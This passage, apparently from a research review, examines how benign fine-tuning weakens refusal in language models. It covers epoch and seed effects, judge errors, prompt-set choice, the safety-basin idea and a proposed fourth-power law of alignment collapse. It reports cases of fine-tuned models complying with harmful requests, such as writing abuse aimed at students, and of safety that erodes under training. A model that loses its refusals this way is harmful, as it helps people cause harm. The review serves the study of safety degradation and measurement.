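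For the 8B models, accuracy rose by 22 to 54 percentage points, while the share of unsafe answers changed by less than 2 points. Results on ARC and BoolQ are harder to interpret because models trained on these datasets often answered harmful prompts with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

Whether a model fully recovered also depends on the test prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, Alpaca or Science10k, harmfulness fell in a broadly similar way on all four prompt sets. After five epochs on GSM8K, however, harmfulness was well below the original model's level on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, but above that level on 500 BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful.

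Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that more epochs generally improve task performance and also benefit safety, though they say the mechanism is not yet clear. Their experiment supports this for small models trained with LoRA at one peak learning rate and one schedule. The learning rate fell over the epochs, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of repeated passes over the data.

### Comparisons from one to five epochs

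Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used a constant learning rate of 5e-5 instead. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless training examples patterned on Dolly, and translated them from English into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with LoRA, using three random seeds for each language. They measured safety by the compliance rate on SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfils.

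Training for three epochs instead of one rarely changed compliance with English prompts by much. Most of the change therefore happened in the first epoch, and for some models it was large. The table gives compliance with English prompts after one epoch on the English data, at two values of the LoRA multiplier α/r.

| Model | Before | After one epoch, α/r = 2 | After one epoch, α/r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
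| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |

For Gemma-3-1B, quadrupling the multiplier added 21 percentage points within a single epoch. This fits earlier evidence that larger updates can weaken refusal more than additional updates do. It also shows that a flat line from the first epoch to the third does not rule out a severe early loss, since a model that already fulfils two thirds of unsafe requests may have little refusal left to lose.

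When Hawkins and colleagues tested models in the language of their training data, the models sometimes complied less after three epochs than after one. In a smaller set of runs with five epochs, compliance often fell to zero, which they attribute to a collapse in the models' capabilities. A compliance rate of zero doesn't by itself show a collapse, because a model that refused every request would have the same rate. But models that had only regained their original tendency to refuse would probably still have fulfilled some requests, since the original models fulfilled many.

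Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, also tried every number of epochs from one to five. They trained on about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, paired with answers from OpenAI's o1-mini that were mostly refusals or cautious discussion. The goal was to make the models refuse more, and the fine-tuning was not benign because the prompts include harmful requests. Yet with their standard two epochs, the share of unsafe answers on a separate multilingual test rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B.

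Other numbers of epochs led either to similar increases or to many more invalid answers, which were unnatural or irrelevant to the request. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after two epochs and in some cases began to rise, so additional epochs did not help further with the task, and they did not restore safety. Like the benign experiments, these results support the view that harm does not necessarily grow with the number of epochs, but they are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning because the data were unusual.

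### Benign runs with almost no change

The early loss does not always happen either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary benign training as a control in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, using LoRA on the query and value matrices at a learning rate of 1e-4. The average harmfulness score on AdvBench was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after 250 steps, which is about ten passes through the data at their usual batch size of 4.

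A longer control run used 1,000 examples and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Its average score was 1.04 after 300 steps and still 1.04 after 1,000 steps, or about four epochs. The ASR at the end was 4%.

These controls also allow a rough comparison between repetition and fresh data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 after 300 steps on 1,000 examples, when it had seen most of them only once, and 1.00 after 250 steps on the set of 100. Repeating a few examples many times therefore did no more damage than a similar number of steps on more varied data. The difference is too small to show that repetition protects refusal, and AdvBench can miss a loss of refusal that shows up on other tests. In some of Wang and colleagues' other runs, the model lost refusal early and partly regained it as training continued.

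### Why harmful answers may decline late in training

The most favourable explanation is that refusal itself returns. Early in training the model fits the new data poorly, so its gradients are large and may disturb many behaviours at once. Later updates could replace some of these broad changes with narrower ones that serve the task. Kim and colleagues propose a similar idea, that of a more stable region. If this is right, the model should decline more harmful prompts after five epochs than after two, give coherent reasons, and still answer harmless requests normally.

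Vishnubhotla and colleagues' separate refusal evaluator provides a partial test. In the Alpaca runs, compliance and harmfulness corresponded more closely in larger models than in smaller ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, they often moved in opposite directions. Its unsafe answers declined from the first epoch to the fifth, while its compliance increased overall, meaning it refused less often. Qwen3-4B's results don't fit a simple return to earlier behaviour either, because its share of unsafe answers ended far below where it started.

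Reduced capability could also lower harmfulness. Qi and colleagues suggest this explanation for their flat result, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest it for compliance rates of zero. High accuracy on the training task does not rule it out, because a model can become excellent at choosing an answer from A to D and lose the ability to write a paragraph about anything else. Researchers can check for this by giving the same checkpoints harmless requests that need answers of similar length. Hawkins and colleagues did so after one epoch and found that Qwen3-0.6B had become less likely to fulfil both kinds of request, harmless and unsafe, which suggests a general decline.

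A model that gives fewer unsafe answers is not necessarily safer, because it may give more invalid answers rather than more safe ones. In one two-epoch run of Llama-3-8B by Zhang and colleagues, 13.9% of answers were unsafe and 79.2% were safe. In three repeat runs, only about 12% were unsafe, but the safe share also fell, to about 71% to 72%, because more answers were invalid.

Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca is less likely to have lost general writing ability, because it was trained on long, free-form answers averaging about 680 tokens, whereas the ARC answers were a single token. Its harmfulness still declined over the epochs.

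The falling learning rate may also contribute. If Vishnubhotla and colleagues' schedule ended at zero, the first two epochs accounted for about 62% of the learning rate summed over all updates, and the last epoch for only 4%. In the Dolly runs by Kim and colleagues, each cut lowered the learning rate by 15%. They probably cut it once per epoch, because cutting it after every update would have almost stopped training within 30 updates. The tenth epoch would then have run at about 23% of the initial rate.

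Smaller updates can explain why harm stops increasing, but they do not directly explain why it decreases. Noise may explain the decrease. At a high learning rate, differences between batches keep shifting the weights, and these shifts shrink as the rate falls. Kim and colleagues found that random noise in the weights destroys safety before it does much damage to general ability, so reducing noise could restore some refusals without lowering task accuracy. Continuing training from the second epoch twice, once at a constant rate and once with a falling rate, would test this conjecture directly. If harmfulness declines only with the falling rate, the schedule is responsible.

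However, compliance can fall without learning rate decay. In experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, the learning rate was constant, and compliance often reached zero after five epochs. Their result is better evidence for reduced capability than for a return of refusal.

Judge error is also possible. If a classifier marks incoherent answers as unsafe, a model that becomes incoherent and later recovers will seem to lose and regain safety. To rule this out, researchers could have people read a sample of answers to the same prompts from the second and fifth epochs and count the refusals.

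The evidence does not favour one explanation for every model. A partial return of refusal is plausible for the 8B models, which became more accurate at their tasks and did not end up notably more harmful. It poorly explains the results for Llama-3.2-1B, whose compliance increased, and for the five-epoch runs by Hawkins and colleagues, where compliance disappeared altogether.

### How far "more epochs, less refusal" holds

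The number of epochs means little without the size of the dataset. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten obedient-agent examples, none of which contained a harmful request. They used a batch size of 10 for Llama-2, so each epoch was a single update. The share of harmful prompts whose answers got the top harmfulness score rose from 0% to 54.2% after three updates and 72.1% after five, then fell to 68.2% after ten. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

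In this extreme case, refusal clearly fell with more epochs, at least up to the fifth for Llama-2 and the tenth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The examples were designed to weaken refusal, so the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary data, but the timing may be more general. On a dataset with thousands of examples, the first epoch contains hundreds of updates, and any rapid early drop in refusal may be over before a researcher saves the first checkpoint. On a very small dataset, the same early stage can stretch over many epochs.

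Fine-tuning on a benign dataset of about a thousand examples or more often makes a model less likely to refuse, but the experiments do not show that refusal generally keeps declining through the third, fourth and fifth epochs. They also do not establish that longer training reliably restores refusal. Lower harmfulness sometimes comes with worse answers to all prompts, and small models may refuse less and less even while their answers appear safer.

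It is also unclear how much the pattern depends on epochs. None of these studies compares refusal between models trained on repeated and fresh examples with the same number of steps and the same learning rate schedule. Without that comparison, the total number of steps and the learning rate schedule are at least as likely to matter as the number of times the model sees each example.

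## Errors from seeds, judges and incoherent answers

Two fine-tuning runs with the same model, data and settings end with different refusal rates because each depends on a random seed, a number that typically fixes the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. Judges and test prompts add further errors. Together these errors can be as large as many of the differences between epochs or batch sizes that researchers try to explain.

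### How much seeds differ

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues did 120 LoRA runs, using three seeds for each combination of eight chat models and five benign datasets. Every run had 200 steps, a batch size of 8 and a peak learning rate of 2e-4. They measured harmful compliance, the share of 288 harmful requests that the fine-tuned model at least tried to fulfil, according to a judge model.

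Results from the three seeds for the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. That median includes datasets that hardly affected refusal, and for the three that usually weakened it, the median was about 7 points. The table shows some of the results, including one from a smaller set of full fine-tuning runs.

| Model and data | Method | Before | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
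|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | LoRA | 3.1% | 24.7% | 26.4% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | LoRA | 0.7% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, Code-Alpaca | LoRA | 1.4% | 13.2% | 35.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | full | 0.7% | 68.8% | 53.5% | 84.4% |

The three Qwen3-14B runs differed only in their seed. If they had instead been runs of one, two and three epochs, the results would look as if refusal collapsed and then recovered with more training.

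The seed can also determine whether a run counts as harmful. Cao and colleagues classed refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 points. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some of the three seeds met that threshold and others did not.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a smaller but still substantial spread. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs, using LoRA, a learning rate of 2e-5 and five seeds. The spread was widest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, when the model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe SORRY-Bench requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning still made the model substantially more harmful in all four combinations of model and dataset. Seed variation therefore casts doubt on small differences between training settings,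 but not on the basic finding that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

### Prompt error and seed error compared

A list of harmful prompts is a sample of all the harmful requests a model could receive. Suppose a model's true attack success rate (ASR) is 10% and a researcher tests it on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{520}} \approx 0.013$$

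or about 1.3 percentage points. The measured ASR will usually fall between 7.4% and 12.6%.

Differences between seeds add more error than the sampling of prompts. If results from different seeds follow a normal distribution, the median gap between the highest and lowest of three runs is about 1.6 standard deviations. A median gap of 5 points therefore implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, more than twice the error from sampling prompts. Some of those 3 points are also prompt error, since each model answered only 288 requests, but much of that error cancels because all the models answered the same ones. Testing on thousands of prompts would shrink the prompt error but leave the seed error almost unchanged.

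With one run per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so differences of up to about 8 points could easily be due to chance. With five seeds per setting, that 8-point range shrinks to about 4 points. One run per setting is enough to detect a very large effect, but not to tell whether refusal falls steadily, levels off or partly recovers.

Assuming a similar spread between seeds, some earlier results are more reliable than others. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5, the share of answers with the top harmfulness score rose by 16 to 23 points at all four batch sizes, which is too large and too consistent to be chance. The slightly higher share at batch size 128 than at 64 is well within the spread between seeds. The 7-point decrease that Kim and colleagues report over ten epochs on Dolly is borderline. If those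 figures are from checkpoints of one run, they share a seed, which makes them easier to compare with each other, but another seed might not produce the same decline.

### Temperature and repeated answers

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Fraser and colleagues tested their models at 0 and at 0.7. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the results from different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run might have concluded the opposite.

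When the same models were tested five times each at a temperature of 0.7, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one attempt and wrote the abuse in another.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently four chat models respond to the same harmful prompt, without fine-tuning them further. Each model answered 876 prompts five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 0, the label changed between attempts for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%.

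At temperature 0, which should in principle give the same answer every time, Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors.

Most of these changes cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so the overall refusal rate is much steadier than the label for any one prompt. Larsen found that labels were least stable for prompts that a model sometimes answered. This may explain why scores vary more after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning probably turns some firm refusals into borderline cases.

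The direction of the temperature effect is not reliable either. Larsen measured the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and suggests that the answers there may have been too incoherent to be helpful. Temperature therefore has to stay the same throughout a dose-response curve, and curves measured at different temperatures are not directly comparable.

### Different data at the same dose

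The training data can matter more than any of these sources of noise. Cao and colleagues held the dose fixed and made 21 LoRA runs per dataset with their seven main models. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. The median increase in harmful compliance was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 points for Code-Alpaca. GSM8K's mathematics problems and MedQA's medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points.

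Training on GSM8K was nearly harmless for six of the seven models, but OLMo-2-13B's compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama-3.2-3B. With the same training recipe, the model refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 49.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

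The same questions can have very different effects when paired with different answers. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Dolly and Alpaca with answers that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself, then trained that model on them. The model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers. Neither the number of steps nor the learning rate can explain this difference.

Results from different datasets do not belong on one dose-response curve. If the longer runs used Alpaca and the shorter ones used GSM8K, longer training would seem to reduce refusal even if the number of steps had no effect.

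### Incoherent answers counted as harmful

Models trained on the one-letter or one-word answers in ARC and BoolQ often answer safety prompts with a single letter or word too. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3 marked the answer as unsafe.

Judge errors can account for most of a measured loss of safety. After training on ARC, a multiple-choice dataset, the share of answers that Llama Guard marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. These increases are poor evidence of lost safety because a single-letter answer gives no help with a crime. The researchers think Llama Guard is unreliable here because such exchanges differ from those it was trained on.

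They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model (here GPT-2) assigns a text low probability. The Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have more answers marked unsafe. They conclude that in these cases Llama Guard wrongly counted a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

The same error can make a defence look better than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes after training to keep them closer to the direction of the model's original safety training. For Qwen3-4B on ARC, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had 4.5% unsafe answers, compared with 48.7% for the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint. In the Llama models, SafeLoRA also made answers to safety prompts more coherent. If it did the same in Qwen3-4B, much of the 44-point difference may reflect more coherent answers rather than restored refusal.

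Incoherence can instead make a model look safer under a different judge. The judges Cao and colleagues used could label an answer incoherent, and incoherent answers did not count as compliance.

### Keyword lists and judge models

Keyword matching becomes less accurate when fine-tuning changes a model's style. A chat model usually refuses with a stock phrase on the keyword list, but after fine-tuning it may decline in other words. When Cao and colleagues asked a Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, it replied that doing so "is not recommended". Their judge correctly counted this as a refusal, but a short keyword list could miss it.

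Heimann and Jacob chose a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because, they note, keyword matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, and the size of the error depends on each model's style. If the style keeps changing during training, so does the error, and refusal can appear to decline when only the wording has changed.

Human labels give a rough measure of how often automatic judges err. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people judged whether answers to harmless and unsafe XSTest prompts were refusals. Keyword matching agreed with their consensus on 90.0% of answers, and WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, agreed on 96.3%.

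However, judge models are not always better than keyword matching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used keyword matching to detect refusals of harmless prompts because Llama Guard 3 usually found fewer of them in fine-tuned Gemma models. Llama Guard's main task is to detect harmful content, so this result is a reason to choose a judge trained to recognise refusals, not to prefer keyword lists in general.

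Two judges can also give different results for the same answers. Larsen had Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 answers, and their labels matched on 89.1%. The Llama judge labeled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and the Claude judge 8.3%, a rate almost 50% higher. The Claude judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, probably in part because it ran at a temperature of 1.0.

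The two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues agreed more closely, on 98.7% of answers after LoRA, though they had the simpler task of separating compliance from everything else. Agreement fell to 93.3% after full fine-tuning, when the answers were less fluent. One judge put compliance at 53.5% for a Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly and 79.9% for one trained on Code-Alpaca, while the other gave 59.4% and 73.3%. The gap between the two models was 26 points under one judge and 14 under the other, so no fixed correction would make the judges' rates match.

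### Refusal, harm and the choice of prompts

Some disagreements arise because the evaluators measure different things. Fraser and colleagues found that the compliance of Llama-3.2-1B did not decline with further training on either Alpaca or Dolly. That seems to conflict with the late fall in this model's unsafe answers that Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported, but it broadly agrees with their separate compliance results. (The two studies used different learning rates, so the agreement is only approximate.)

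A model can attempt more harmful requests without its answers becoming more harmful. Fraser and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose over the epochs, but the average toxicity of its answers to hate-speech requests changed much less. In one case, the evaluator counted a harmless remark about the economy as fulfilling a request for insults to use against a mother-in-law.

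The choice of prompts can also reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails. SORRY-Bench also covers topics such as political persuasion and unqualified medical advice, so the model may have become more cautious about some subjects and less cautious about others. The trend over the epochs was similar on both sets. Refusal can therefore decline and then improve on several prompt sets but return to its original level on only some of them.

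Label stability also varies by topic. In Larsen's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, labels were unstable for 89% of the copyright prompts and none of the self-harm prompts.

### A minimum design for a reliable curve

A reliable curve needs several seeds per setting, preferably at least five, and should show every run as well as the average. Using the same seeds and data samples across settings makes differences easier to detect. Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with five seeds, using both the standard loss and a loss that gave more weight to the final answers. The model refused an average of 81.0% of harmful prompts with the standard loss (standard deviation 1.7 points) and 85.7% with the modified loss (4.3 points). The ranges overlap, but each pair of runs used the same training examples, and the modified loss led to more refusals in all five pairs.

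Checkpoints should be close together early in training. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had already risen by a median of 18 points after 50 steps and 22 after 200. They evaluated early checkpoints for only one seed per combination, so the timing is less certain than the final results.

Researchers should also check coherence at every checkpoint. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100 and excludes answers below a threshold. This filter can remove refusals along with nonsense, so a study of refusal should report incoherent answers as a separate category. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity. When a model has learned to answer only with letters or single words, they suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training task.

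Two judge models from different families should label every answer at temperature 0, and people should read a sample of the answers the judges label differently. If the judges' labels produce curves with different shapes, neither curve is reliable on its own.

Finally, evaluations should also test the same models on harmless prompts. In Heimann and Jacob's runs with the standard loss, refusal fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful prompts and from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates shrank by only 2 points, from 75.7 to 73.7. The model answered more harmful requests mostly because it refused less in general, and only slightly because it had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

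This control also needs several seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds over 12 epochs of training meant to adjust what Qwen3-8B refuses. The share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed between the seeds by at most 2.3 points, but the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts differed by up to 8 points.

Testing one training setting with five seeds, eight checkpoints and 870 prompts (520 harmful and 350 harmless) requires 34,800 answers. Larsen generated about twice as many for a single study.

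## Gradual or abrupt decline

Theories differ on how refusal declines during benign fine-tuning. Refusal might hold inside a safe region and fail at its edge, fall very slowly at first and then faster, or fall fastest at the start. In the most detailed measurements, which used a very low learning rate, safety usually fell slowly and then quickly. At ordinary learning rates, most of the decline can happen within the first few dozen steps.

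### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea of the safety basin. They shifted an aligned model's weights θ in a random direction d and measured

$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\,\hat d)$$

where S is the ASR and α sets the size of the shift. They scaled the direction separately for each layer, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its own size. They did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, using 80 AdvBench prompts and keyword matching.

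In all four models, the ASR stayed close to its original level for small shifts, then rose so steeply that Peng and colleagues compare it to a step function. General ability instead declined gradually as the shift grew. The models still wrote fluently where the ASR was high, so incoherent answers do not explain the rise.

Yang and colleagues later defined the basin formally. For two random directions, it contains every shift, up to a fixed maximum, at which S stays at or below a chosen threshold. A gradually rising ASR would also produce a basin under this definition, so the claim of a sharp edge depends on the measurements, which were fairly coarse. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps per axis. If these covered shifts from -0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring points differed by 5% of each layer's size, and a rise spread over a few percent would look abrupt.

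The basin's width varies between models. Peng and colleagues score it by averaging 100 minus the ASR over random shifts of up to half of each layer's size. Llama-3 scored highest, followed by Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, although all four had an ASR of 2.5% or less before any shift. Larger models also had wider basins.

Inside the basin, safety stays flat only for plain harmful requests. When Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that worked on the original model, slight shifts in the weights made many of the prompts fail.

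Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays inside its basin, the region of weights around the original model where it remains safe. This is close to true by definition. It does not establish how much benign training would take a model to the edge of the basin, and their fine-tuning runs used harmful examples.

### Random noise and training

Kim and colleagues also shifted the weights at random in their noise test, and safety disappeared when the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.004. They do not say how they scored the attack success rate in this test. Keyword matching would count incoherent answers as unsafe, but the MT-Bench score was falling only slowly, so incoherence is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

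Training moves a model much less than this noise does. Adding noise of 0.004 to each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 335 (0.004 × √7,000,000,000). Kim and colleagues plotted the ASR of fine-tuned models against how far their weights had moved, and those distances go up to about 6. If they measured straight-line distance across all weights, training weakened refusal while moving the weights less than a fiftieth as far as the noise did. The basin would then be far narrower in the directions training takes than in random directions, and its width under noise would be a poor estimate of how much training is safe.

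Kim and colleagues also blended the original weights back into a fine-tuned model. An equal blend of the two apparently had an ASR below 3%. If the fine-tuned model was their default Dolly model, which had an ASR of about 16%, a proportional change would have put the equal blend near 8%. Most of the rise in ASR would then have occurred in the second half of the path from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, as expected if there is a basin around the original weights.

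### How a steady change can look sudden

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term shallow safety alignment for safety training that mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Making refusal openings more likely in an unaligned model is enough to make it about as safe as an aligned one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to remove this weakness by training a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers.

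A model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so an answer that begins "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that begins "Here are" usually complies. A small change in the probabilities of the first few tokens can therefore change the whole answer.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this after benign fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its ASR from 0% to 59.6%. Forcing its answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR to 2.1%. In a version with only 256 extra safety examples, the same phrase cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening was only part of the explanation there.

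Guo and colleagues also compared how strongly each layer favoured refusing and complying openings. The fine-tuned model still represented refusal, and its signal for refusal rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's activations at the first answer position from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing.

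A contest of this kind can turn a steady internal change into a sudden visible one. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability p. The log-odds of refusal are

$$z=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In a hypothetical example, training lowers z by 2 every 100 steps. As z falls from 4 to 2, 0 and -2, the refusal rate falls from 98% to 88%, 50% and 12%. The refusal rate therefore falls by 10 percentage points in the first 100 steps and by 38 in each of the next two sets of 100, even though z falls at a constant rate.

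The prompts in a test set do not all start with the same log-odds. The next table applies the same steady decline to three equally large groups of prompts.

| Steps | Starts at z = 2 | Starts at z = 6 | Starts at z = 10 | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| 200 | 12% | 88% | 100% | 67% |
| 300 | 2% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 400 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 33% |
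| 500 | 0% | 2% | 50% | 17% |
| 600 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 4% |

Each group of prompts loses most of its refusals within about 200 steps, but the average refusal rate falls in almost a straight line. A researcher who tested only at steps 0 and 600 would see the rate drop from 96% to 4% and might call it a collapse. The contrast between abrupt changes in individual prompts and the gradual average is stronger at temperature 0, because a single prompt can switch from refusal to compliance between consecutive checkpoints.

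### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that refusal loss starts very slowly and then accelerates. In their account, training at first mostly misses the small number of weight-space directions that safety seems to depend on, then curves into them. This would explain why benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even though an update for an unrelated task should mostly miss so few directions in a model with billions of weights.

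They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. Let Δu be the fall in that average since fine-tuning began. They assume that the aligned model matches the ideal answers exactly, so no small change can improve it. The starting point is then like the bottom of a bowl, where the slope is zero, and for a small change in the weights Δθ

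$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that nearly all of the curvature lies in a few sensitive directions. If s is the distance moved along them and λ is the smallest curvature among them, the loss is at least about ½λs², so doubling the distance quadruples this lower bound.

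To find how quickly s grows, they treat training as gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient descent in which the weights always move straight down the slope of the fine-tuning loss. Over a short time t, the change in the weights is

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

where g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The term −tg is the initial direction of travel. Springer and colleagues assume that it is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions and so adds almost nothing to s. The term with Hg is the bend in the path. If the part of Hg that lies in the sensitive directions has size γ, then s grows as ½γt², and

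$$\Delta u\;\gtrsim\;\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12\gamma t^2\right)^2=\tfrac18\,\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

A model with only two weights makes the bend easier to see. Let a be the weight that matters for the new task and s the weight that matters for refusal. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − γas. At the start the loss has a slope only in a, so a grows at speed 1 and equals about t. The slope in s is proportional to a, so changing s reduces the loss only once a has grown. As a result, s moves at a speed of about γt and has moved about ½γt² by time t.

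The bound grows with the fourth power of t, so doubling t multiplies it by 16. If the initial gradient already points into the sensitive directions, s grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling t only quadruples the loss. For example, if a hypothetical loss were 0.01 after 50 steps, fourth-power growth would give 0.16 after 100 steps and 2.56 after 200, while quadratic growth would give 0.04 and 0.16. Springer and colleagues suggest that failures that look sudden are smooth growth of this kind.

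In plain gradient descent with small steps, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, or the cumulative learning rate when the rate varies. The law therefore predicts that doubling the learning rate does as much damage as doubling the number of steps. The Alpaca runs by Qi and colleagues do not fit this well, because one run produced more harmful answers than another with over three times its cumulative rate. But those runs used AdamW and different batch sizes, which gradient flow does not describe, so they limit the law's practical use more than they refute it.

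### Limits of the law

The result is a lower bound that holds only until some unspecified time near the start of training. If the initial gradient overlaps slightly with the sensitive directions, by an amount ε, the fourth-power term dominates only once t exceeds roughly 2ε/γ. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but the law then holds only if the bend in the path is strong enough to outpace the rotation.

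The published proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from a quantity of order t⁴, and for small t the error can be larger. At t = 0.01, t³ is 100 times t⁴. The lower bound can then be negative, in which case it constrains nothing. The two-weight example avoids this because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. A real model's safety loss is not, so the general law needs a further argument to control the error.

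Even a correct version of the fourth-power result would not directly predict a refusal rate. When the probability of refusing falls from 98% to 88%, its log-probability falls by only about 0.11, and at temperature 0 the model may still refuse every time. If log-probability follows a fourth-power decline, the refusal rate could therefore stay flat for longer than the log-probability and then drop more steeply.

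Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory experimentally. They used 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and found that curvature was concentrated in a few directions, as the derivation assumes. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with those directions. In full fine-tuning, datasets with more overlap generally did more harm, with one exception. There was no such clear relationship with LoRA.

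These runs are scored only at the end, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices track how refusal loss grows over time. The results also conflict with the paper's statement that fine-tuning always increased harmfulness. With LoRA on 100 mathematics problems, Llama's average harmfulness score fell from 1.11 to 1.10, while Qwen's rose from 1.24 to 3.63. These experiments do not test the predicted exponent of four.

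### Elasticity

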